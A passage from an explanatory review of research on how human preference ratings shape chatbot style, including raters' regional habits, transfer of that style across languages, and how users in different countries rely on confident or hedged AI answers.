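Chooi's main test measured how closely each model's writing as a whole, not just its use of single words, resembled Nigerian and American English. It compared how often each pair of neighbouring words occurs in two sets of texts, on a scale from 0 (identical frequencies) to 1 (no pairs in common). Before chatbot training, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 had similar positions between the two varieties. Training then moved Llama 2 towards Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 slightly away from it.

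Part of the difference was in contractions, as training made Llama 2 favour "it is" and "is not" but moved Llama 3.1 towards "it's". Chooi cites earlier research that describes formal English in Nigeria as a sign of knowledge and learning, and most Nigerians learn English at school rather than at home. If Nigerian raters did reward formal answers for sounding educated, they would have passed on their community's way of sounding expert to Llama 2.

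This argument has several weak points. Chooi infers from Meta's probable use of Scale AI that Nigerians rated answers for Llama 2. Meta also changed other parts of its training between the two models. The Nigerian sample contains only written English, while the word pairs typical of the American sample include "do you", "I was" and "and then", which look like conversation or storytelling. Llama 2 may therefore have moved towards formal writing in general. Chooi replies that Llama 3.1 should then have become more formal too, but Meta may simply have wanted a more relaxed chatbot by 2024.

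The theory about "delve" and Nigeria remains unproven, and the evidence for a broader Nigerian influence is suggestive at best. Still, the dispute is a reason to doubt the simple account that American raters teach American style. If raters' own habits matter, those of Filipinos, Bangladeshis and Nigerians may matter as much as those of Americans.

### How a modest majority becomes near-uniform output

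Even a mixed pool of raters can produce a chatbot with one style. Suppose raters choose between a direct and an indirect version of the same answer, and those in group A prefer the direct version 70% of the time, compared with 30% for group B. With these invented figures, we can work out the effect using the formulas from the previous section.

1. The pool is 90% group A and 10% group B. Overall, it prefers the direct version 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66% of the time.
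2. The reward model learns one score for each version. The gap that best fits a 66% preference is ln(0.66/0.34), which also happens to be about 0.66.
3. Training multiplies the odds of the direct version by exp(gap/β). With β = 0.1, that is exp(6.63), or about 760.
4. If the chatbot gave both versions equally often at the start, the odds are now 760 to 1, and it gives the direct version about 99.9% of the time.

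The next table repeats the calculation for other pools.

| Group A's share of the pool | Pool prefers direct | Reward gap | Direct answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 60% | 54% | 0.16 | 83% |
| 75% | 60% | 0.41 | 98% |
| 90% | 66% | 0.66 | 99.9% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.85 | 99.98% |

Adding a few raters from group B hardly changes the result. When they make up a quarter of the pool, the chatbot still answers directly 98% of the time. The chatbot doesn't quite match group A's preferences either, since group A's members chose the indirect version in three cases out of ten and the chatbot almost never gives it.

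Juzek and Ward measured a 52.4% preference for the version with more of the favoured words. If a model started by giving that version in half of its answers, this preference would raise the share to 72% with the same β.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **Everyone shares one score.** The reward model doesn't know which group a rater or user belongs to. If it did, it could learn a separate score for each group.
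- **The preference is the same for every question.** Raters may like directness in answers about capital cities and dislike it in answers about bereavement. A reward model can learn that difference, and the chatbot would then vary its style by topic.
- **The penalty for drifting is weak, and training goes nearly as far as it can.** With β = 1, the direct version would appear only 66% of the time. OpenAI used β = 0.02 for InstructGPT, a weaker penalty than in the example, but it trained for a limited time and mixed in ordinary text, so the model need not have reached the extreme that the formula predicts.
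- **The chatbot gives both versions at the start.** If only 1% of its answers were direct, the same training would raise the share to 88%, not 99.9%. If it never gave one of the versions, raters could not choose it at all.

Chatbots give very similar advice on everyday dilemmas, even when people disagree about what to do. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues wrote more than 2,000 dilemmas, such as whether a worried manager should admit to being afraid of layoffs. Ten people chose between two courses of action for each dilemma, and 25 models each gave advice on it 20 times. Where the people split about evenly, a model's 20 answers agreed with each other more than 91% of the time on average. Answers from ten models of different families agreed at least 83% of the time.

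The calculation predicts this pattern, but raters' majorities may not be the cause. Taubenfeld and colleagues did not test what produced the uniformity, and they told the models to commit to one action. They also studied which advice the models gave, not its wording.

### Do raters in different regions prefer different answers?

The example assumes that groups of raters differ. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tested this without company guidelines in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 models. Participants wrote their own questions, and many chose topics that touched on their values or that people in their country argue about. Up to four models replied to the first message, and participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers deliberately did not tell them what a good answer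 was.

Participants ranked the models differently by region. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower in the United States, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. A company that asked only Africans could have chosen a different model from a company that asked only Asians.

These shifts are partly noise. Kirk and colleagues found that rankings also changed a good deal between random groups of 100 people, and most regions in the sample contained only a few countries. Regions may also have ranked models differently because their people asked about different things, since one model did well in conversations about controversies and poorly in ordinary ones.

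The makeup of the rater pool also mattered within a single country. Kirk and colleagues simulated choosing one model for everyone in the United States, based on the ratings of a small group. When only white participants chose, the population as a whole did at least as well as with a representative group, but non-white participants were worse off, a loss that an average score can hide. Even the most popular model came top in only 45% of the opening rounds in which it appeared.

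PRISM offers little evidence about style. Kirk and colleagues tested whether features of the replies could explain their scores:

- Longer replies, numbered lists and replies that ended with a question scored higher.
- Line breaks, refusals and phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" lowered the score.

Together these features explained only 6% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.06). Style could still matter to raters, because the analysis did not include hedging, directness, formality or technical vocabulary. Kirk and colleagues had also told the models to keep their replies to 50 words or fewer, which left less room for differences in style.

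Nearly all the conversations in PRISM were in English. The participants were English speakers who do paid online studies, and they skewed white, Western and educated. Someone in Indonesia who takes part in English studies may expect things of a chatbot that are closer to what an American expects than to what their neighbours expect. PRISM may therefore understate the differences between countries, and it can't show how people judge answers in their own languages.

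### When all the candidate answers are alike

Recruiting raters from more countries helps only if they have different answers to choose from. For the Community Alignment study, Zhang and colleagues commissioned a survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the same five countries as the dataset. Each person saw 20 everyday requests in their own language (or in English, for some in India), with four answers to each. Two answers reflected opposite values, one was balanced, and one was an ordinary answer from a Llama model.

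The values came from two scales that political scientists use to compare countries. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual freedom. For example, an answer to someone who writes that they are struggling with a loss could draw on religious faith or say that healing takes time.

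People within each country differed widely in the answers they chose. Zhang and colleagues then gave the same requests to 21 models and used GPT-4o to judge where the answers fell on the two scales. In English, nearly all the models gave answers on the secular and self-expression side. These answers matched the preferences of 41% of people, meaning that those people's average choices scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest scores among the models.

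This uniformity also limits what training can teach a model. Developers usually get candidate answers by running a model several times on the same request. When Zhang and colleagues did this with everyday requests, only 15% of the four-answer sets included a traditional answer, and 30% included a survival answer. A rater who preferred traditional answers usually had to pick among secular ones, so developers could not learn that preference from the choice.

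To fix this, they asked one model to write all four answers together and told it that the answers should "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because having one kind of answer in the set makes another of the same kind less likely. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional answers and 53% for survival answers.

To see whether this helped, they trained two Llama models on requests from PRISM, using different sets of candidate answers. Training on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, barely moved the models towards any of the four values. With deliberately different answers from a single model, the trained models expressed the chosen value better than the original models about 70–90% of the time. GPT-4o both picked the preferred answers and judged the results, so the test shows that models can learn such preferences when the candidates differ,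 but not how well they would learn them from people's less consistent choices.

Zhang and colleagues varied the values in the answers, not their style. A religious answer and a secular one can be equally direct, formal and confident, so the 41% figure doesn't measure how well chatbots match people's ideas of how an expert should sound. The sampling problem could well apply to style, though. If all four candidate answers are blunt, a rater who would prefer a more tactful one can only choose the least blunt, wherever that rater lives.

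## Whether the learned style carries into other languages and dialects

Raters worked almost entirely in English in the early datasets that developers have described. A chatbot may therefore answer a Korean-language question in a style that raters chose in English. This could happen because the model uses the same internal components for both languages, because developers score Korean answers with a reward model trained on choices among English answers, or because the Korean training text was translated from English.

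### Shared representations

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text and comes to use many of the same internal units for several languages. *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (2024) tracked this in BLOOM, an open multilingual model, using copies saved at different points in pretraining. The units that encoded linguistic features tended to overlap more between languages as training went on, although the overlap sometimes dropped sharply, especially in smaller models. Later training in one language adjusts these shared units, so English examples can change a model's Korean answers.

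*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) tested whether a preference against toxic text carries over from English. Training on English preferences alone made models' output less toxic in other languages too. A preference for plain statements over hedges might spread in the same way, but the experiment did not cover style, and toxicity may be an easier case. English speakers often hedge with a separate phrase such as "I think", while Japanese speakers often hedge by changing the end of the sentence. The preference could therefore carry over if the model has learned to avoid expressing doubt, but not if it has only learned to avoid particular English phrases.

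### Reward models used across languages

Collecting human choices in every language is expensive, so researchers have tried using a reward model trained in one language to train a chatbot in another. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) did this for summaries and open-ended dialogue and found consistent benefits, including when people judged the results.

In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) machine-translated 86,000 English comparisons into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, and trained reward models on the English originals and on each translation. They then tested how often each model picked the better of two answers. On average, the models trained on English beat those trained on the local-language translations in all four languages, by 2.6 to 6.0 percentage points.

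The results for Chinese differ greatly from the average. The table shows the accuracy of the reward models built on Llama 3.2, where guessing would give 50%.

| Chinese test questions | Trained in Chinese | Trained in English |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 68.7% | 54.7% |
| Difficult chat | 59.9% | 64.0% |
| Safety | 81.2% | 82.6% |
| Reasoning, including code and mathematics | 52.6% | 79.3% |
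| Average | 65.6% | 70.2% |

The English reward model's lead came from reasoning questions. In ordinary chat, where style probably matters most, it did barely better than guessing. Reward models built on Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern in Chinese. In Spanish, Italian and Korean, however, the English reward models did at least as well as the local ones in ordinary chat.

These results don't show what Chinese or Korean raters would have preferred, because the local reward models learned from translations of the English comparisons and so picked up the preferences in the English data.

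Hong and colleagues also used the reward models to train a chatbot. They generated four answers to each of 10,000 translated requests and trained the chatbot to favor the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one. According to an AI judge, training with the English reward model raised the chatbot's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo by up to 9.3 percentage points, with the largest gain in Spanish. If the English reward model favored confident wording, this training would also have taught the chatbot to use it in Spanish.

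Other results suggest weaker transfer. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), reward models trained on English choices from three Reddit forums picked the better answer only 57–68% of the time in Korean, Thai and Chinese. The same model without this training did so 51–60% of the time.

A reward model can also score the same answer higher in some languages than in others. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave reward models and AI judges the same professionally translated questions and answers in 23 languages. Both tended to give higher scores in languages with less text online, such as Hindi and Hebrew, and the reward models scored English lowest. One reward model scored an answer that accepted a loaded question about free speech at −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian.

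This matters for safety filters, which often use the same cut-off score in every language, but it does not by itself change a chatbot's style. Training compares answers to the same question. Adding 8 points to the score of every Ukrainian answer multiplies all their weights in the formula for the trained chatbot by the same factor, which cancels out when the weights are converted to probabilities. Style would change only if the score gap between hedged and plain answers differed between languages. Researchers could measure that by repeating Fein and colleagues' hedging test with equivalent phrases in each language.

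Reward models may also have habits that do not come from raters. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found that a reward model built on the Chinese model Qwen scored most consistently when prompted in Chinese, while two built on Llama and Gemma leaned towards English. The researchers suspect that the mix of languages in pretraining explains this, but did not test it.

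### Translated and machine-written training data

Translations usually keep traces of the original language, which linguists call translationese. In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish original European Parliament speeches from translations of English ones. They then asked Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 to write similar speeches directly in German or Spanish. The classifiers labeled 60% of Gemini's German texts and 38% of Llama's as translations. In Spanish, the figures were 57% and 35%.

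The traces are easy to miss. Original German speeches use *auch* ("also") more than translations do, and the models used it at a rate closer to that of translations. But the models mostly avoided rarer signs of translation, such as *äußerst* ("extremely"). A native speaker who checked a small sample marked none of Gemini's German sentences as translated. Valentini and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences removes the oddities people notice and leaves the rest.

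The study offers two explanations for the traces. The models may work partly in English internally, or they may imitate translated text in their training data. The traces were weaker in Greek and Pashto, for which models have probably seen fewer translations from English. This fits the second explanation, but the study could not distinguish between them.

A model can sound formal in Chinese because it carries over English grammar, even if nobody rewarded formality. In *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024) found that the sentence structure of Llama 3.1's Chinese was closer to human English than to native Chinese. One pattern typical of English passives, such as "it was built", appeared 10 times in a sample of native Chinese, 56 times in an equal-sized sample from Llama, and 175 times in English. In one essay, Llama wrote the Chinese equivalent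 of "the winner was announced", which is ordinary in English but too formal in Chinese.

Qwen's Chinese was less natural than Llama's, even though a Chinese company makes Qwen. Guo and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers used more machine-written text in pretraining. Such text might also affect reward models. Fein and colleagues found that reward models' scores were slightly related to how typical an answer was of a particular language model. On average, this typicality accounted for about 1% of the variation in how answers were ranked, but for some language models it accounted for 4–16%.

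Preference training can also reduce an English accent. Guo and colleagues trained models to prefer answers written by Chinese speakers over altered versions, such as ones translated into English and back. In question answering, the distance between Llama's sentence structure and that of Chinese writers fell from 12.2 to 9.4 on their scale, but in essays it fell by less than 1 point. *Lost in Literalism* (2025) found that models' translations became more natural when researchers asked the models to refine them. The models could evidently already produce more natural phrasing, and the researchers think training on translation examples had taught them to be too literal.

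### A single exported style or partial adaptation?

All three routes are plausible, but that doesn't show how much of a style carries over. A chatbot might sound expert in the same way in every language, or it might combine what it learned from raters with habits it picked up from text in each language. These two hypotheses make different predictions.

| Feature | Single exported style | Partial adaptation |
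|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Similar in every language, whatever local experts do | Varies partly with local writing, such as fewer hedges in German than in English |
| Formality | The same tone everywhere, with only the polite forms that grammar requires | Local forms of address and politeness, at least in familiar situations |
| Structure | The same length, lists and order of points | Some local ways of organizing an answer |

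Hedging matters most here, but there is little evidence about it. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou found that models hedge more in Japanese than in English, which suggests that the style is not completely uniform across languages.

Formality seems to adapt when the model has a reason to adapt it. In the experiment with workplace emails, Tenzer and colleagues gave GPT-4.5 three kinds of instructions:

1. **Only a request to translate.** The model dropped "I" and "you", as Japanese writers usually do, but still used first names, adding *-san* or *-sama* for the supervisor. Japanese readers rated the tone 5.52 out of 7.
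2. **A Japanese supervisor as the reader, and a request for a polite tone.** It switched to surnames and intensified its apologies and thanks. The rating rose to 5.72.
3. **Rules of Japanese business etiquette as well.** It added job titles and more self-deprecation, such as "my failure to check properly". The rating was 5.83, which was not significantly higher than with the second prompt.

Directness hardly changed. It might be harder to adapt than forms of address, but each set of five emails contained only four to six expressions that the researchers could rate for directness, too few to detect a moderate change.

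The model already knew the Japanese conventions but did not fully use them until prompted. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) found a similar gap with units of measurement. After a single hint about where a user lived, such as the name of a local shop, the best models identified the country about 80% of the time, but they were much worse at choosing the local unit for a temperature or a price. Larger models nearly closed the gap when the researchers told them to work out the user's background before answering. Without any hints, models usually answered in metric units, even though the country they guessed most often was the United States.

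Won and Hu (2026) compare languages more directly in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, 600 advice questions about work, friends, relationships and family. In one condition, the models answered in one of 12 languages, such as Korean, and the researchers analyzed an English translation. In the other, the models answered in English while playing a native speaker of that language.

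The persona answers were generally more direct, while the native-language answers were more formal, concrete and attentive to the other person's feelings. One user complained that a boyfriend always responds to feedback with "I didn't mean to". GPT-5.5's Korean answer suggested telling him that the feedback was not an attack, whereas its English answer as a "native Korean speaker" demanded that he take responsibility.

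Part of this difference may come from translation, because only the native-language answers were translated. The result for directness also depended somewhat on which model judged the answers. For answers written by GPT-4o, GPT-4o's ratings showed no difference in directness, while Claude Sonnet 5 rated the persona answers as more direct.

In a separate test, the models chose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and a less confrontational approach such as mediation, so their answers did not need to be translated. They chose confrontation 34.1% of the time for the original English questions, 32.3% when answering as personas, and 28.8% in other languages. The language of the conversation therefore changed the advice more than the persona did, which is hard to explain if models translate one fixed style. However, Won and Hu stress that their results are not evidence about real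 speakers. More formal Korean answers may or may not be closer to what Korean speakers would write.

The evidence on structure is weaker. In April 2026, Baluta (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same 12 questions three times in each of six languages, collecting 216 answers. French answers averaged 266 words, English 213 and German 205. But German writes compounds as single words where French uses several, so the French answers did not necessarily contain more information. French answers used lists 75% of the time and German ones 64%, a difference of only four answers out of 36 in each language. Baluta also planned to measure hedging, but the results contain no figures for it.

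Baluta's reading of the answers gives a better picture of what adapts:

- **Technical vocabulary.** Claude explained neural networks in German with German terms such as *Gradientenabstieg* ("gradient descent"), but kept the English term in Romanian.
- **Ambiguous questions.** Baluta asked what to do after "they" said it would be better not to come. The German answers asked for more information all three times, whereas the French ones went on to offer reflective guidance.
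- **Mourning customs.** When Baluta asked in Romanian how to honor an elderly relative who had died, Claude did not mention Orthodox customs such as *parastas*, a memorial service. Baluta thought the answer read like a translated English template.

These are one expert's judgments of a few answers from one model, too few to establish a national style. But like the studies of emails and advice, they fit partial adaptation better than a single style used in every language. Models seem to adapt vocabulary and forms of address fairly readily, while at least some keep sentence structure and the general outline of an answer closer to English. None of these studies compared chatbots' answers with what local experts write, so they can't show whether the models have adapted in the right direction.

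### Pretraining text or raters?

Even if a model's style clearly differs between languages, raters may not be the cause. Claude probably learned *Gradientenabstieg* from German text, and a model could learn to hedge less in German the same way. To find out what later training changes, researchers need to compare the chatbot with its base model, which has only been through pretraining.

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) made this kind of comparison with models from 2023 in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*. To test English dialects, they gave models transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints about a secret word, and the models tried to guess the word. The base models did about equally badly with American, Indian and Nigerian speakers, with accuracies of about 5% for Llama 2 and 8% for Mistral. Training helped the Mistral models with all three dialects, but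 most with American English, and the gap between dialects grew from about 1 percentage point to as much as 17.1.

Most of this change came from training on example answers, before any training on preferences. In one version of Mistral, this training raised accuracy by 29.3 points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerian speakers and 15.2 for Indian speakers. The people or models that write example answers may therefore matter more than raters, at least for how well a model understands dialects.

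Training intended mainly for English also improved reading comprehension in most of the nine languages tested, and never made it significantly worse. Results for answering questions from a passage were mixed. Two of the four chatbots improved in most languages, but another became significantly worse in six of the nine, and all four became worse in Bengali. The examples used for one of the improved chatbots were meant to be in English, but about 13% were in other languages, which probably helped.

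Ryan and colleagues also found that a reward model's preferences don't always carry over to the chatbot trained with it. Their reward model ranked countries much as Americans do in opinion polls (the correlation with a 2017 poll was 0.93), but the chatbot's rankings stayed close to its base model's. Ryan and colleagues think this is because questions about countries rarely came up in training. By contrast, every answer has a style, so training affects style whatever the question is about. But if almost no training questions are in Bengali, a chatbot's Bengali style might still come mostly from pretraining.

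These tests measured accuracy and opinions. A similar test of style would put the same questions to a base model and the chatbot built from it in several languages, then count the hedges in their answers. The invented figures below illustrate how the results could help distinguish between the explanations.

| Hedges per 1,000 words | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20 | 10 |
| Chatbot, if training exports a single style | 8 | 8 |
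| Chatbot, if the preference carries over but local habits survive | 8 | 4 |
| Chatbot, if the preference stays in English | 8 | 10 |

In the third row, the base model already used half as many hedges in German as in English, and the finished chatbot has the same ratio. Someone who studied only the finished chatbot could easily attribute the difference to German raters.

To separate the effect of the raters from that of the example answers, researchers would also need a copy of the model saved after training on the examples but before training on the raters' preferences. To trace a style to one community, they could train copies of the same model, each on the choices of raters from a different country.

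Base models are awkward to test because they continue a text rather than answer a question. Researchers usually have to show them a few sample answers first, and hedges in those samples would affect the count of hedges in the output. Recent base models were also trained on many chatbot answers from the web, so they may already reflect some of the raters' influence.

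## What happens to users' trust in other languages and countries

A chatbot's style in Japanese or German matters mainly if it changes what users do with its answers. Rathi and colleagues offer the most direct evidence. They measured how often AI models sounded sure of wrong answers in five languages, and how often people relied on that kind of wording in four of them.

### How sure the models sounded

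Rathi and colleagues gave GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 the same 7,494 exam-style questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Each prompt began with ten sample answers, five expressing certainty ("There is no doubt that it is A") and five expressing doubt ("It might be B"). The sample phrases were the ones crowdworkers in each language had suggested most often. Three readers per language then rated the phrases GPT-4o produced, which the researchers grouped as weak, moderate (such as "It is most likely") or strong.

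GPT-4o hedged in 59% of its Japanese answers. It used strengtheners in 80% of its Mandarin answers, 53% of its German ones and 42% of its English ones. These rates roughly match linguists' findings on how often people hedge in these languages. But GPT-4o may have copied some of these habits from the sample phrases instead of learning them in training.

The percentages also exclude answers without an epistemic marker. Every sample answer had a marker, but GPT-4o included one in only 77% of its Japanese answers, 55% of its German ones, 29% of its English ones and 23% of its Mandarin ones. Strengtheners appeared in roughly 29% of all German answers, 19% of all Mandarin ones and 12% of all English ones, so by this count GPT-4o sounded certain most often in German, not in Mandarin.

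When GPT-4o used a strengthener, it was wrong 11% of the time in English, about 15% in German and Japanese, 16% in French and 18% in Mandarin. The Llama models did much worse. When the smaller one used a strengthener, it was wrong 38% of the time in English and 77% in German.

### How often people relied on confident wording

For the second part, Rathi and colleagues recruited three groups of 45 people who said they spoke English and either French, German or Japanese at an advanced level. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. As in the earlier American experiments by Zhou and colleagues, they saw only the opening words of the AI's reply, such as "It is most likely", and chose whether to use the answer or look it up later.

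Users relied on AI answers with strengtheners (expressions of confidence) 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. The English figure is an average over the French, German and Japanese speakers, so the lower French figure doesn't show that confident French is less convincing than confident English. The French speakers treated epistemic markers about the same in both languages, and were probably less willing than the other groups to rely on the AI in either one.

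The other two groups did react differently to their two languages. German speakers relied less on answers with strengtheners in German than in English. Japanese speakers relied more on answers with every kind of marker in Japanese, including hedges, so they were less likely to look up a hedged answer in Japanese than in English.

French and German speakers also relied slightly less on plain statements in those languages than in English. This may matter more in practice than the results for strengtheners, since chatbots often answer without a marker unless someone asks for one. For Japanese, the paper reports greater reliance only on answers with a marker.

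The test included only five strengtheners in each language. If people relied on one of them 20 points more often than on the other four, that phrase alone would raise the average by 4 points.

### The risk of relying on a wrong answer

Rathi and colleagues combine the two parts into a measure that they call overreliance risk:

overreliance risk = P(user relies | strengthener) × P(answer is wrong | strengthener)

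The bar means "given that the answer contains a strengthener". In English, people relied on 66.34% of such answers and GPT-4o got 11.26% of such answers wrong, so the risk is 0.6634 × 0.1126, or 7.47%. In Japanese, it is 0.7891 × 0.1485, or 11.72%.

The same figures also give the risk of the opposite mistake, looking up an answer that was right. This risk, shown in the last column of the table, is the share of people who did not rely on a strengthener multiplied by the share of strengthened answers that were right.

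| Language | People relied | GPT-4o was wrong | Relied on a wrong answer | Looked up a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% | 29.9% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% | 38.2% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.6% | 32.2% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% | 18.0% |

The risk of relying on a wrong answer is 1.57 times as high in Japanese as in English. This ratio is the product of two others:

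- **Readers.** People relied on strengtheners 1.19 times as often in Japanese (78.91 ÷ 66.34).
- **Model errors.** GPT-4o's strengthened answers were wrong 1.32 times as often in Japanese (14.85 ÷ 11.26).

How people read the cues therefore accounts for less than half of the gap. If people had relied on Japanese strengtheners only as often as on English ones, the Japanese risk would have fallen from 11.7% to 9.9%. If GPT-4o's confident answers had been as accurate in Japanese as in English, the risk would have fallen to 8.9%.

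Lower overall accuracy in Japanese, rather than style, may explain much of the difference in errors. GPT-4o got about 19% of all the questions wrong in English and 23% in Japanese, a ratio of 1.20. Of the 1.32 ratio, that would leave a factor of only about 1.10 to be explained by a greater tendency to sound sure when wrong. This split is rough because the overall error rates include answers without a strengthener.

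In French and German, model errors explain the whole increase. People relied on strengtheners less than in English, 0.82 times as much in French and 0.93 times as much in German, which on its own would have made these languages safer. But GPT-4o's strengthened answers were wrong more often than in English, 1.42 times as often in French and 1.37 times as often in German.

The larger Llama model had an overreliance risk of 24% in English and 42% in Japanese, a ratio of 1.77. The factor for readers is still 1.19 because the researchers used the same reliance rates for all three models. The factor for errors rises to 1.49, which is not surprising because Meta did not design the model to support Japanese.

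### When is relying more often a mistake?

Relying more on the answers would also have helped Japanese speakers, because they would have looked up far fewer that were already right. In Zhou and colleagues' game, relying on an answer gained or lost a point. By that scoring, the table's figures imply that users would earn an average of 0.55 points per strengthened answer in Japanese and 0.51 in English, even though GPT-4o made more mistakes in Japanese.

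The order changes if relying on a wrong answer does more than about twice as much harm as relying on a right one does good. The English reliance rate and error rate then give the better result. A wrong capital city in a quiz might not do that much harm, but a wrong dose of medicine easily would. Whether the Japanese figures show a harmful degree of trust therefore depends on what people use the chatbot for.

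### Gaps in the measure

The measure covers only answers with a strengthener. To compare total risk in two languages, researchers would have to repeat the multiplication for hedged, moderate and plain answers, weight each result by how common that kind of answer is, and add them up.

This could change the comparison between Japanese and English. Strengtheners appeared in 42% of GPT-4o's English answers that had a marker, so about 3.1% of those answers were both strengthened and likely to mislead a user (0.42 × 7.47%). In Japanese, 59% of answers with a marker were hedged, which leaves at most 41% with a strengthener. If the true share with a strengthener was below about 27%, confident wrong answers would have misled people less often in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues argue that Japanese speakers lose this advantage because they rely on hedged answers too. They may be right,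 but their measure excludes hedged answers, so it does not test the argument.

The researchers also used different questions for the two parts of the measure, counting errors on exam questions and testing reliance with geography trivia. Multiplying the error rate by the reliance rate assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often. This holds in the experiment, where participants never saw the answer itself, but in ordinary use people sometimes notice that an answer makes no sense.

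The reliance test excludes Mandarin because the models produced too few hedges in it, but Mandarin may well be one of the riskier languages. GPT-4o's strengthened answers in Mandarin were wrong 18% of the time, so the risk would be about 12% even if Mandarin speakers relied on them no more than people did in English. The risk would be as low as in English if Mandarin speakers relied on these answers only around 40% of the time.

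All three models date from 2024. Newer ones make fewer mistakes on such questions, which should lower the risk in every language. The gap between languages could shrink or grow, depending on whether accuracy improves faster in English or in other languages. Readers' habits may change more slowly, although two more years of using chatbots could have affected them too.

### Were the Japanese hedges as weak as the English ones?

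GPT-4o's most common hedges in English were phrases like "It could be X" and "There is a possibility that it is X". In Japanese they were mostly versions of *X da to omou*, which means "I think it's X". In the American experiments, people relied on "I think it's" far more often than on hedged answers overall. Participants may have relied more on Japanese hedges partly because those phrases expressed less doubt.

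German has a similar problem. *Es ist wahrscheinlich X* ("It is probably X") was one of the common weak phrases in German, while "It is likely X" was moderate in English.

The way Rathi and colleagues chose their raters may have contributed to this. They first had fifteen people in each language rate a sample of phrases, then kept the people whose ratings best matched the researchers' own. The researchers' scheme gives "I think" as an example of a weak phrase, so people who read the Japanese equivalent as fairly firm would have been less likely to be chosen.

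Unequal hedges cannot explain why Japanese speakers also relied more on moderate and strong phrases, although those may not have been equivalent either.

Rathi and colleagues suggest another explanation. People may learn to discount hedges in a language where speakers use them all the time. This can be rational. Suppose an adviser is right 75% of the time and says "I think" before 60% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Someone who hears "I think" should still expect the answer to be right 69% of the time. If the adviser says it before only 10% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, the figure drops to 43%. "I think" is therefore a much stronger warning from a speaker who seldom says it.

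Japanese users who discount a chatbot's hedges would be making a mistake only if the chatbot hedges more selectively than people do. Nobody has published the figures needed to check this, namely how often a chatbot hedges its right and wrong answers in Japanese and how often human experts hedge theirs.

### Do confident phrases sound weaker in Japanese?

Terranova and colleagues found that Japanese readers assigned lower probabilities to confident phrases than readers of six other languages. This seems to conflict with the high reliance on strengtheners in Japanese, but several differences between the studies could explain the discrepancy.

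Terranova and colleagues asked how sure the AI seemed, whereas Rathi and colleagues asked whether people would use the answer. Readers in one language can hear less certainty than readers in another and still rely on the answer more. In an invented example, a Japanese reader might take a phrase to mean 75% certainty and consider that good enough, while an English reader takes a similar phrase to mean 80% but wants at least 85% before relying on it.

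The studies also chose their strong phrases differently, which could explain much of the conflict. The study of seven languages counted every phrase that GPT-5 mini wrote to express high confidence as strong, regardless of how strong it sounded to readers. The reliance study counted a phrase as strong only if at least two of its three Japanese readers had rated it 6 or 7 out of 7. A mild phrase such as "I think there's no mistake" would lower the Japanese average in the first study but would not count as a strengthener in the second. The second study placed a similar phrase from GPT-4o, *X de machigainai to omou*, in its moderate group.

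The samples may also have affected the results. The first study had only nine Japanese readers. The second had 45 Japanese speakers, but all spoke advanced English, and people who know only Japanese may react differently.

Researchers could resolve the conflict by asking the same Japanese speakers both questions about the same phrases and then repeating the test with English phrases that people rate as equally strong.

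### Turkish speakers who found ChatGPT smarter in English

Some people may trust a chatbot less in their own language. For *When AI feels more human*, Armagan-Bogatekin (2026) interviewed 33 Turkish speakers who had used ChatGPT in both Turkish and English. They commonly found it more competent and intelligent in English but felt emotionally closer to it in Turkish. Those with weaker English were especially likely to find it humanlike in Turkish.

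Research on human experts similarly distinguishes expertise from benevolence. A user may find the Turkish answers kinder and the English ones more knowledgeable, so their response to a single question about trust could favor either language.

The participants may have been right about the difference in competence. Armagan-Bogatekin cites earlier tests in which ChatGPT performed worse in Turkish than in English, including a score of 49% on common-sense reasoning in Turkish. Participants also complained that it sometimes handled Turkish expressions and customs poorly. Readers who can't check the facts could reasonably use such awkward wording as a cue to competence.

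English itself may also sound expert to people who associate it with science and universities. If so, even a perfectly worded Turkish answer might seem less authoritative than an English one. The interviews cannot separate this effect from the quality of the answers, because participants saw whatever ChatGPT wrote in each language.

### Friendly and casual chatbots in ten countries

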